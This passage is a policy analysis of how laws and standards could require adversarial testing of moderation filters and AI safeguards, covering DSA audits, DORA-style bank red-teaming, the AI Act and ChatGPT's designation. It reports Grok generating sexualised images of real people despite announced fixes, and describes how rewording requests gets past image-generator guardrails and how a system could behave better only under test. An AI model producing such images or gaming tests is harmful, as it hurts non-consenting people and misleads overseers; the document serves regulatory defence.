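Security standards come closer to requiring attack tests. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, has published EN 304 223 for AI systems. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, developers must test a system's security before release, including how it behaves under misuse and manipulation, and operators should test it again before deploying it. The standard also encourages the use of independent testers. HackerOne sells such tests, so it has an interest in interpreting the standard as demanding. A trained classifier probably counts as an AI system, but a hash-matching tool might not.

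CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, are writing standards for what the EU AI Act calls high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Those requirements include accuracy and resistance to attack, among other things. But ordinary moderation filters aren't on the Act's high-risk list, so these standards could only serve as a model for them.

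Scored benchmarks are sets of test items with a fixed scoring method. Vassilev and colleagues list six for jailbreaks, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, uses its AILuminate benchmark to grade chatbots from poor to excellent, mostly by comparing their rate of unsafe answers with that of reference models. A regulator could make one of these grades the pass mark for chatbots, but the grade would not help in testing a filter that looks for hate speech in a platform's posts. HateCheck is closer to that task, but it is a research tool and not an agreed standard.

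NIST is also working on how to run such benchmarks. NIST says its draft guide to automated testing of language models was open for comment until the end of March 2026. The draft advises testers to report their margin of error and not to draw conclusions from a score beyond what the benchmark covers, ExecutiveGov reports. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that scores AI models on data their developers never see, which keeps the test items out of the training data. A hidden set of altered posts would fit well into this programme, but the first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

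None of the documents in this table sets a pass mark for a moderation filter:

| Document | Status | What it covers | Does it apply to platform filters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST attack vocabulary | Published March 2025 | Names for types of attack | Yes, if they use machine learning |
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | Planning tests of AI | Yes, in general terms |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | In progress | Red teaming of AI | Yes, in general terms |
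| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | In progress | Quality and safety of text-to-text AI | Probably to language models used as moderators |
| ISO/IEC 25389 (the Partnership's framework) | Published June 2025 | Maturity of trust and safety practices | Indirectly |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Security of AI systems | Probably, if they use AI |
| CEN-CENELEC standards for the AI Act | Late | Requirements for high-risk AI | No |
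| MLCommons AILuminate | Released December 2024 | Unsafe answers by chatbots | No |

### Why a pass mark is hard to set

Suppose a standard required 80% recall on altered hateful posts. A filter that catches 395 of 500 scores 79% and fails. If the company then shows that 10 of the 105 missed posts weren't hateful, the filter has caught 395 of 490, or 81%, and passes. Ten is realistic, because Hartmann and colleagues disagreed with roughly one in ten of the supposed misses they read. Companies would have good reason to dispute labels if a fine depended on them.

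An average score can also hide a filter's weakness in a less common language. If 95% of a platform's posts are in English and 5% in Maltese, a filter with a recall of 85% in English and 30% in Maltese averages 82% and passes. Scoring each language separately would expose the weakness, but each language would need a good test set and qualified reviewers. National laws also differ. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States, so a test based on the law would need different labels for the same post.

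A pass also loses its value as evaders find new methods. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look strong until someone tries an attack their designers didn't foresee. They also cite a theoretical finding that if a language model has any chance of behaving in a forbidden way, some prompt will make it do so. Most models could then never meet a standard that allowed no successful attacks, so the standard would have to specify how much skill and time an attack must take. Vassilev and colleagues still consider testing before release useful, because it can block many attacks and make the rest too difficult for most attackers.

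The hardest problem is the trade between missed harm and wrongful removal. Consider three invented filters:

| Filter | Recall on altered posts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 70% | 3% |
| C | 55% | 2% |

Filter C is worse than A on both counts, so no company should choose it. Whether B is better than A depends on how many permitted posts it is acceptable to lose to catch one more hateful post. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences on all such qualities at once, which would rule out C but couldn't decide between A and B. A technical committee has no special competence to make that choice, because the choice depends on how much lawful speech is worth giving up. A legislature could make it by setting a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate.

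Hash matching is the best candidate for a pass mark. People rarely disagree about whether one picture is a cropped copy of another, and the answer is the same in every language. A regulator could require a tool to recognise, say, 95% of known images after re-saving and slight cropping, with a limit on false matches. In its draft minimum standards, Ofcom asks for evidence about performance but sets no such figure, even for hash matching.

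### A legal duty that arrived before its standards

The EU has already tried to apply technical duties to AI before the standards were ready. The AI Act's requirements for the uses on its high-risk list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Makers of high-risk AI for regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

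Lawmakers gave the late standards as one reason for the postponement. Without them, companies faced higher costs than expected in working out how to comply. But official guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were also late, so lawmakers might have postponed the original date even if the standards had been finished.

The delay will have effects beyond those 16 months, because the requirements apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. A company that launches a high-risk system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting them. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

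A law that required filters to meet a robustness standard that doesn't yet exist could run into the same trouble. Lawmakers could avoid it by first requiring companies to test their filters and report the results, and adding a pass mark only where a workable one exists. Testing would still need an agreed method for counting altered posts, but people can settle that long before they agree on how many a filter may miss.

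Another option is to use general wording, as the EU did when it banned AI systems that generate child abuse material unless they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That ban applies from 2 December 2026. General wording lets a duty start on time, but companies can't be sure what they must do until regulators or courts explain it.

### How EU banks undergo compulsory attacks

In banking, authorities first gained experience with simulated attacks under a framework called TIBER-EU. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 EU law on the computer security of financial firms, then made such attacks compulsory for the most important firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details, several of which are based on experience with TIBER-EU.

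National or EU financial authorities decide which firms must be tested. They normally have to include banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, the largest insurers and stock exchanges, and payment companies that have handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the past two years. An authority can exempt one of these firms if its risks don't justify a test, or add a firm outside these categories. Selected firms must be tested at least every three years, unless the authority sets a different interval.

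The testers attack the live systems behind the bank's critical functions. This shows how the whole organisation responds, including its staff, but it can also crash a system or expose customers' data. The bank must therefore assess the risks beforehand, and it may suspend the test in exceptional circumstances.

The procedure has five main steps:

1. The bank lists all its critical functions and explains which of them the test should cover and which it would leave out. Its management body approves the list, and the bank submits it within six months of the authority's first notice. The authority must approve it too.
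2. An outside firm studies who might attack the bank and how, which usually takes about four weeks. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software and web addresses that imitate the bank's own. The bank's test leader then selects at least three attack scenarios, taking account of advice from the authority and the testers. Only one scenario may depart from known threats and explore a possible future one.
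3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks. They try to reach agreed targets, known as flags, such as access to a payment system. If they get stuck, the bank can help them past the obstacle so that they have time to test the defences behind it.
4. The testers report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and the bank's defenders within ten. The two sides also replay the attack together and discuss what else might have worked.
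5. Once the authority has confirmed that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. The plan must give the cause of each weakness and name the staff responsible for fixing it.

If everyone uses the full time and the attack lasts 12 weeks, the total is about 60 weeks, not counting the time the authority needs for approvals.

The bank chooses and pays its testers, but it can't hire them if the authority finds they don't meet the requirements. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such attacks and two more testers with at least two years each. The testing firm must be insured and provide references from at least five earlier assignments. If no qualified firm is available, the bank may hire a less experienced one and take extra precautions.

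A bank may also use its own staff as testers with the authority's approval, but it must bring in outside testers for every third test. A bank that tests every three years might therefore use outside testers only once in nine years. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outside testers, according to *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. The firm that researches the threats must always be external.

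Secrecy is central to the method. Only a small team inside the bank, its management body, the authority and the outside firms know about the test, and they use a code name for it. The bank's defenders learn of it after the attack has ended. The European Commission expects that knowing earlier would make them more alert than usual and distort the result.

The authority takes part in every phase and receives weekly updates during the attack. Afterwards it gets the testers' and defenders' reports, the summary and the repair plan. It can ask the bank to leave sensitive details out of the reports and the summary, including anything that would help a real attacker. The bank then receives an attestation that gives the dates of the test, the functions it covered, whether the bank used its own staff as testers, and the documents the authority examined. The attestation doesn't have to include a score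 or the number of flags reached, so two banks that followed the procedure can receive the same attestation even if testers reached every flag at one and none at the other. The regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the findings, and testers may not disclose them without permission.

### What would carry over to filters

A regulator could copy the way banks choose the attacks for their tests. Before a test of a drug-sales filter, for example, an outside researcher would find out which code words and image tricks sellers use. The platform and the regulator would then agree on three scenarios, one of which might use a trick that sellers haven't adopted yet. This would make the test more realistic than a fixed list of misspellings. A platform would also find it harder to leave out the language its filter handles worst if it had to explain the omission and get the regulator's approval.

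Keeping tests secret from most staff would also be useful. A platform that knew the date of a test could lower its filter's threshold for a few weeks and then raise it again. If only a handful of senior staff knew, the testers would be more likely to see the filter as it normally runs. Platforms could also adopt the rule on helping testers who get stuck. If the sign-up check blocks a tester's account, the company can provide one that works so the tester can go on to test the filter.

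The live attack is harder to carry over to moderation. A bank can mostly confine the damage from a test to its own systems, but a platform can't, so most of the test should run on a copy of the filter. The experience requirements would also need adjusting, because banks can draw on an established security industry, while few firms could show five earlier assignments attacking moderation filters. A regulator could start with lower requirements and raise them as the market grows.

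The banking timetable is too slow for filters. By the time a 60-week procedure ended, evaders would have changed their methods and the company would probably have updated its filter several times. A short test every few months, with a fuller one every year or two, would give engineers results while they were still relevant.

The biggest difference is in what counts as a successful attack. If testers reach a bank's payment system, they have found a breach that the bank should close, however often the attack works. If one altered post gets past a hate-speech filter, that proves very little, because any filter that leaves lawful speech alone will miss some hate speech. Tightening a bank's defences may annoy staff and customers but rarely silences anyone, whereas tightening a filter can block lawful speech. Banks also have a financial reason to want a demanding test, because a real attack could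 cause them heavy losses, while a platform often bears little of the harm when abuse reaches its users.

The banking model would be easiest to apply to filters for which one successful attack is enough to justify a repair. Getting an AI model to give working instructions for a nerve agent is that serious, and blocking such answers restricts little lawful speech. A known abuse image that gets through after a slight crop is similarly clear evidence of a fault. Testers of hate-speech filters, however, would still have to report error rates.

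## What happens to the results: publication, repair and penalties

A very large service that fails its yearly audit under the DSA doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. According to Article 37, in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the company must take "due account" of them and, within a month of receiving them, adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any other steps it has taken against the breach. The company must still comply with the DSA, so rejecting good advice is risky, but it pays a fine only if a regulator brings its own case.

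### From a negative opinion to a repair

Suppose an auditor finds that a filter catches only 40% of rewritten hateful posts, concludes that the company's measures against illegal content are ineffective, and therefore gives a negative overall opinion. The auditor might then recommend that the company raise that share to 65% within six months without catching more permitted posts. The European Commission expects a timeframe for each recommendation and, in its template for the company's reply, asks for milestones and results. But nobody has to repeat the test when the six months are up. The next auditor will look at the filter again within about a year, possibly with a different method.

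A company can also respond to an audit without planning any changes. In its implementation report, X (2025) listed the planned measures as "not applicable" in all ten entries. The entries cover 14 duties that its auditor, BDO, had rated "positive with comments" because nothing had triggered them in the audited period, and BDO had recommended no changes. The report leaves out risk assessment and risk reduction because BDO gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. An open investigation can therefore delay repairs, because the auditor waits for the Commission and the company receives no recommendation to answer. The wait can be long, as the Commission's case against AliExpress took 28 months.

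Clear examples of an audit leading to a better filter are hard to find. X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, and Pornhub again refused site-wide age verification despite a finding of non-compliance. KPMG counted a higher share of positive conclusions in the second round of audits. Companies may have repaired some faults, but better record-keeping or more lenient auditors would also have raised that share.

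There is also little sign of audits in the Commission's cases. The Commission regards them as one source among several for its supervision, but the evidence it lists for its fines against Temu and AliExpress doesn't include an audit report. Both lists are incomplete, so it may have used audit reports it didn't list.

### What the Commission has fined companies for

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover for breaching the DSA. It can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income, according to EDAA's *Enforcement and Penalties under the EU Digital Services Act*. X received the first fine under the DSA and Temu the second (Slaughter and May, 2026).

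| Date | Company | Result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | €120 million fine | Transparency, including an incomplete archive of advertisements |
| May 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine | Poor risk assessment and ineffective safeguards |
| November 2026 | Temu | Preliminary finding | Ineffective product checks, moderation and sanctions |
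| December 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Inadequate action against scam advertisements |

Of the three fines, only AliExpress's depended directly on whether the safeguards worked. Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that sellers got round the product checks by listing goods in the wrong category, where the requirements were less strict. AliExpress had too few staff to check the categories, and its controls missed false categories before the listings were published. Many illegal products stayed on sale for several weeks after AliExpress had identified them.

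The Commission also objected to how AliExpress measured its own moderation. The company relied on a single figure, which didn't show whether moderation stopped illegal products from appearing or from returning in a similar form. The Commission came close to asking for a measure of robustness, because a banned product that returns under a new name is an altered item. Commission staff ran their own tests and found large numbers of illegal products still circulating. As with its test purchases on Temu, the Commission does not describe trying to get past the checks itself.

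AliExpress called the fine disproportionate (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*) and plans to appeal (DW, 2026), so the EU courts may decide how much evidence the Commission needs.

In the first Temu case, an independent organisation bought and tested products for the European Commission. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The sample covered product types chosen for testing, so it can't show what share of all products on Temu is unsafe. But the Commission only had to show that Temu had seriously underestimated the risk, and the sample was good evidence of that, especially alongside data from customs authorities. The Commission also criticised Temu for relying on general information about online shopping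 instead of specific evidence about its own service, such as testing. A company that never tests its safeguards may therefore breach its duty to assess risk, although the DSA doesn't explicitly require adversarial testing.

The November case concerns the safeguards themselves. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu compares new listings with ones it has already found non-compliant, but that this system doesn't focus enough on unsafe products. Temu also often failed to follow up on its own spot checks.

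The Commission makes a similar complaint about Meta. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk of scam advertisements remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four yearly risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram. If the Commission confirms this, the finding will be strong evidence that yearly reports alone don't make a company repair a known weakness.

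### Repairs after a fine

A fined company must also submit an action plan. Under Article 75 of the DSA, the plan must include an independent audit of the repairs and name the auditor and the method. This audit is a much better opportunity for an adversarial test than the ordinary one, because the Commission decides whether the plan is sufficient. The Commission could reject AliExpress's plan unless it requires the auditor to list disguised products in a test copy of the system and count how many the checks catch.

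AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit its plan. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, then had a month to comment, and the Commission has another month to decide. Its decision could come as late as 20 December, five months after the fine, and AliExpress would then get more time to make the repairs.

A company can avoid a fine by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding. Meta did this for its systems for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Under Article 74, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the Commission can fine a company for breaking a binding commitment. Commitments would suit adversarial testing well. If a company promised to test its filter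 on new altered posts every three months and send the Commission the results, a missed test would be easy to prove.

### Publishing weaknesses

A published list of the spellings that got past a drug-sales filter would be useful to drug sellers. Companies are already allowed to leave such a list out of the public audit report, provided they send the complete report to the Commission and the national regulator and explain why they removed it. The altered posts themselves belong in a confidential annex sent only to those two authorities.

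A company could still inform the public without them by publishing the rule tested, the number of posts and attempts, the false positive rate, and recall on original and altered posts. Publishing separate figures for each language is riskier, because evaders who see a recall of 30% in Maltese would know where to concentrate. But Maltese-speaking users have a strong interest in knowing that the company protects them badly.

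Regulators could solve most of this problem by giving the company 90 days to repair the filter before the detailed figures are published. The deadline has to be fixed, because otherwise a company could keep a weakness secret forever by never repairing it. Some weaknesses will outlast any reasonable deadline. No company can teach its filter to recognise all implied hate in three months, but publishing that fact reveals little to people who write implied hate, because they already know that it often gets through.

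Companies also have a reason to label embarrassing results as security risks, so a regulator should be able to overrule a company's removal of a passage and publish it. The Commission is willing to disclose weaknesses in the systems it investigates. Three months before AliExpress's repair plan was due, it announced that miscategorised products had got past the company's checks. The announcement probably did little harm, because sellers were already miscategorising products to avoid the checks.

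### Fines for missed material and lawful speech

If companies pay for the posts they miss and nothing for those they wrongly remove, they will remove more. Suppose a filter estimates the probability *p* that a post breaks the rule. A wrongful removal costs the company *W*, and a missed violation costs it *M*. The company minimises its expected cost by removing the post when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

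If missing a prohibited post and removing a permitted one cost a platform the same amount, it minimizes its costs by removing posts that are more likely than not to break the rule. If fines make a miss nine times as costly, the platform removes every post with more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule, and about nine in ten of the posts just above that threshold are permitted. A penalty that made wrongful removals as costly as misses would bring the threshold back to 50%.

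Courts have given weight to this incentive. In 2020, the French Constitutional Council struck down a duty to remove certain illegal posts within 24 hours of a report, backed by fines of up to €1.25 million for companies, partly because platforms would probably have deleted reported posts whether or not they were illegal. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU Court of Justice upheld a copyright law that in practice makes large platforms filter uploads, relying on the law's safeguards for lawful material. The court said a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it couldn't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads.

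A pass mark based only on recall would be hard to reconcile with that judgment. Also scoring how filters treat permitted posts would reduce this problem. A recall-only pass mark might also conflict with Article 8 of the DSA, which forbids any general obligation to monitor what users post, because a platform can hardly guarantee high recall without scanning everything. A duty to test the filters a company already uses avoids that conflict.

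The Commission's recent cases are a poor guide to how large the effect on speech would be, because they mostly concern unsafe products and scams. Wrongly blocking a toy listing costs the seller money, but it rarely stops anyone from taking part in political debate. According to IP Helpdesk (2026), the AliExpress decision also concerned how the company handled risks across its platform, not individual listings. A fine for a badly run system gives a company less reason to delete every doubtful post than a fine for each missed post would.

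### Limits under the US First Amendment

US lawmakers have less room to penalize platforms for poor moderation, because the First Amendment can protect moderation decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent disputes over Florida and Texas moderation laws back to the lower courts. But the majority said that selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed can be protected speech, and that a state can't interfere merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. Most hate speech is legal in the United States, so a fine for missing too much of it would probably be unconstitutional. A fine for missing known child abuse images would be easier to defend, because the First Amendment doesn't protect those images.

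A duty to publish results raises the separate problem of compelled speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they offer if the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. Appeals courts have disagreed about how this test applies to moderation. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit blocked Florida's requirement to give a detailed reason for each removal but allowed most of the state's general disclosure rules, while the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's disclosure rules in full. The Supreme Court set both judgments aside in *Moody*.

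Two 2024 Ninth Circuit rulings are more worrying for supporters of a testing duty. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California requirement that platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would force them to take positions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a duty to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful content online. California would have kept those assessments confidential, so a confidential annex may not satisfy the First Amendment even if it keeps information from evaders.

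A recall figure is more factual than a company's opinion about what harms children, particularly if testers apply the company's own rules. But someone still has to decide which posts count as hateful, and a company could argue that publishing the figure forces it to endorse that judgement. The safest testing requirement in the US would cover illegal material, or specific claims a company makes to customers about its filter, since states can already punish deceptive advertising.

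### When a company passes

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. Measurements on the road helped expose the fraud. A platform could similarly filter posts from test accounts more strictly than posts from ordinary ones. New test items don't prevent this, but unannounced checks on the live service make it harder.

A company that passes honestly may still use the result to defend itself. If a terrorist recruits through altered posts, for example, the company's lawyers could argue that its filter met the official standard. How far this helps depends on the law. Under the DSA, an auditor's positive conclusion doesn't bind the Commission, so it was able to fine X over an advertisement archive that FTI had found compliant. California's SB 813, by contrast, would have given certified AI developers legal protection.

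Supporters of protection argue that companies will test more willingly, and share more damaging results, if they get something in return. Limited protection would achieve much of this. A regulator could agree not to fine a company solely because of a weakness that the company itself found, reported promptly and repaired on time. Passing a test could also count as evidence that the company took reasonable care. Neither measure would stop a regulator from acting on new evidence, or a victim from suing over harm that the test didn't cover.

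### Small services

Fines based on turnover are lower for smaller companies, but the cost of a test isn't. Under Article 52 of the DSA, national regulators can fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaching a duty, as Prighter shows. For a forum with annual turnover of €100,000, the maximum is €6,000. If an outside test costs €10,000, the forum would save money by paying the maximum fine instead, since complying would take a tenth of its turnover.

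If all small services were exempt, evaders could move to the ones with the weakest filters, and the exemption would also cover some small forums that exist mainly to share illegal material. A regulator could instead exempt small services by default and test the risky ones at its own expense. Where many small services buy the same filter, testing the vendor's product once makes more sense than charging every customer for the same test. The services would then only need to show that they use a recent version with suitable settings.

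### Penalties for failing, for not testing and for not repairing

Fines for bad results can discourage testing. Suppose a company expects a bad result with probability *p* and would then pay a fine *F*. The test costs *c*, and the fine for not testing is *N*. If the regulator always notices a missing test, the company saves money by testing only when

*pF* + *c* < *N*

If a test costs €100,000 and carries a 50% chance of a €10 million fine for a bad result, the expected cost of testing is €5.1 million, and the fine for not testing has to exceed that. If a first bad result carries no fine, any fine above €100,000 for not testing is enough. A lawmaker who wants honest tests should therefore punish missing or falsified tests heavily and be lenient about a first bad score.

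Under the DSA, a company risks a fine of up to 6% of turnover for ineffective safeguards but only up to 1% for giving the Commission misleading information about them. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, those limits are €600 million and €100 million. A company that thinks the Commission won't discover the truth may therefore have a financial reason to hide a bad result, though it could still face the larger fine if the Commission finds the weakness some other way.

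There is a good case for fining a company that knows about a weakness and does nothing. The company should get a fixed period to repair the filter, or to show that a repair would catch too many permitted posts. A second test would then check the repair. Fining the company for its first score could punish it for a trick that nobody had seen before the test. Penalizing inaction also fits recent cases, such as the illegal products that stayed on AliExpress for weeks after the company had identified them.

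Regulators can most easily justify fining a company for a low score alone in hash matching, where a pass mark is also easiest to set. For hate speech filters, a low score should normally lead to a repair plan and another test before the regulator considers a fine.

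## Rules for AI safety filters and how far moderation is a precedent

The EU is stricter with the makers of the most capable AI models than with platforms. Article 55 of the AI Act requires those makers to run and document adversarial tests, while very large platforms can decide for themselves whether to test their filters this way. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned certain AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban doesn't mention adversarial tests, but the makers of most image generators could hardly show they comply without them.

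### The duty to attack one's own model

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This includes the models behind the best-known chatbots.

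The article does not specify who carries out the attacks, how long they last or what result is good enough. It covers the model and the largest dangers it poses, not each filter around it. A provider could therefore comply without measuring how often people get hateful text past its guardrails.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. Their safeguards have to withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's refusals. Besides running their own tests, they have to bring in qualified independent evaluators. A company can do without these evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process,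 or if it started looking early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days.

It makes sense to excuse a company that searches for an evaluator and finds none, because few laboratories can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. But a company could make its search fail by offering evaluators poor access or a low fee.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed must show in another way that it meets Article 55. When they amended the AI Act in 2026, the European Parliament and Council noted that such codes create no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

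The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. This gives the Commission a clearer power to run attacks than the DSA does, but after four months of enforcement there is little evidence of how it works in practice.

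### A ban that depends on the safeguards

The new ban, in Article 5 of the AI Act, covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the regulation and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

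If an app advertises that it can undress people, the regulator only has to establish its purpose. Nobody needs to attack its guardrails. Most image generators have a lawful purpose, and for them the ban applies only if two conditions are met:

1. The forbidden output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that output, taking account of foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

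According to recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The company has to allow for foreseeable ways of getting around them that need no significant technical modification, which clearly include rewording a request.

Suppose a company tests its image editor with photographs of 200 adults who have agreed to take part. It asks the editor in plain words to undress each of them, and the editor refuses every time. Then the testers rephrase the requests, using euphemisms, other languages and several innocent-looking steps, and 24 of the 200 succeed. They repeat those 24 requests five times each, and 20 of them succeed at least four times. The company now knows that the forbidden output is reproducible and that its safeguards have a foreseeable gap. Had it stopped after the plain requests,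 it would have had a perfect score and no evidence about circumvention. (These numbers are invented.)

The testers need consenting adults because the exception for authorised red teaming covers only child abuse material. Someone who tested the editor on a stranger's photograph might break the ban as a user. Consent doesn't make the test less valid, since the editor can't detect it.

The duty to test is still indirect, so a company breaks no rule merely by never testing, and one that tests badly may believe it has done enough. The law also doesn't specify how often a safeguard can fail and still count as "reliably" preventing something. If an image editor gets 10,000 requests a day to undress someone and refuses 99.5% of them, it still produces 50 such images a day. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar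 som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final guidelines would be a good place to describe a minimum test, including the number of attempts and the kinds of rewording.

Companies that distribute nudify apps may also come under pressure. The Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how these apps reach users through their platforms, Stanciuc reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

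### How Grok's safeguards failed

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the edited pictures publicly. A plain request was usually enough, so even a simple test before launch would probably have exposed the problem.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had produced in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. Its broad definition of sexualised images included people in swimwear. The group didn't examine the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people who had not consented.

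X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or very similar requests. The sample was small, but a failure rate of about two in three in the later round leaves little doubt that the fix was incomplete.

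Regulators reacted quickly, but only after the pictures had spread. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, but said the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate images made with the standalone Grok service. The European Commission opened proceedings under the DSA on 26 January, partly to find out whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Scott and Jahangir report that X was still under investigation on 1 December. Neither the DSA nor the UK Act had required anyone to attack Grok's guardrails before launch.

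The new ban would have covered only some of these images. It excludes realistic pictures that show no uncovered intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it would not apply to many of the bikini pictures, although other laws may forbid them. A test for the ban must therefore use a narrower definition than the campaigners did, or it will wrongly count images the ban doesn't cover as breaches.

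### ChatGPT under two laws

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It was the first chatbot to receive this status and had reported 159 million monthly EU users, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". News outlets reported different deadlines. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, and The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) gives the end of December.

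The DSA fits a chatbot imperfectly. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026), a media law researcher, considers the designation defensible but points out that lawmakers designed the DSA for services that distribute other people's content, while a chatbot also creates its own. The DSA defines content moderation as dealing with material that users provide. This arguably covers a guardrail that checks a user's request but not one that checks the chatbot's answer, so OpenAI might not have to publish the error rate for answer checks, which are the more important of the two.

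OpenAI must in any case assess the systemic risks of the service, reduce them and pay for a yearly audit. Recital 32 of the AI Act's 2026 amendments makes these DSA duties the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system that is part of a very large service or is one itself. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate separately.

This arrangement avoids duplicate work, but it relies on documents that have often been weak on filters. Scott and Jahangir found, for example, that X acknowledged in its 2026 risk assessment that AI features make synthetic intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated the images mostly as something made elsewhere. An official who started from this assessment would learn little about Grok.

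The audit process is also slow. OpenAI's first audit period begins around January 2027, so the first audit report may not be ready until about January 2028 and may not be public until that spring. Until then, the Commission has only OpenAI's own assessment to start from.

Under recital 32, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a confidential annex to a DSA audit showed that ChatGPT produced banned images, the AI Office might have to get OpenAI's permission to use that finding or else repeat the test. This is a poor rule for safety testing because a company has a strong reason to refuse when the result is bad.

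The AI Office has the power to run its own test. It is solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act against AI systems in very large services and against most systems whose maker also built the underlying model. It can order companies to give access to their systems, inspect their premises and appoint independent experts and auditors. When it finds a breach, it can recover the full cost of its enforcement work from the company. It could therefore choose and pay a specialist laboratory itself, which would avoid the dependence that weakens the DSA's yearly audits.

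In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many of the open questions to be answered only through the Commission's supervision. Mast expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with search functions once they have enough users.

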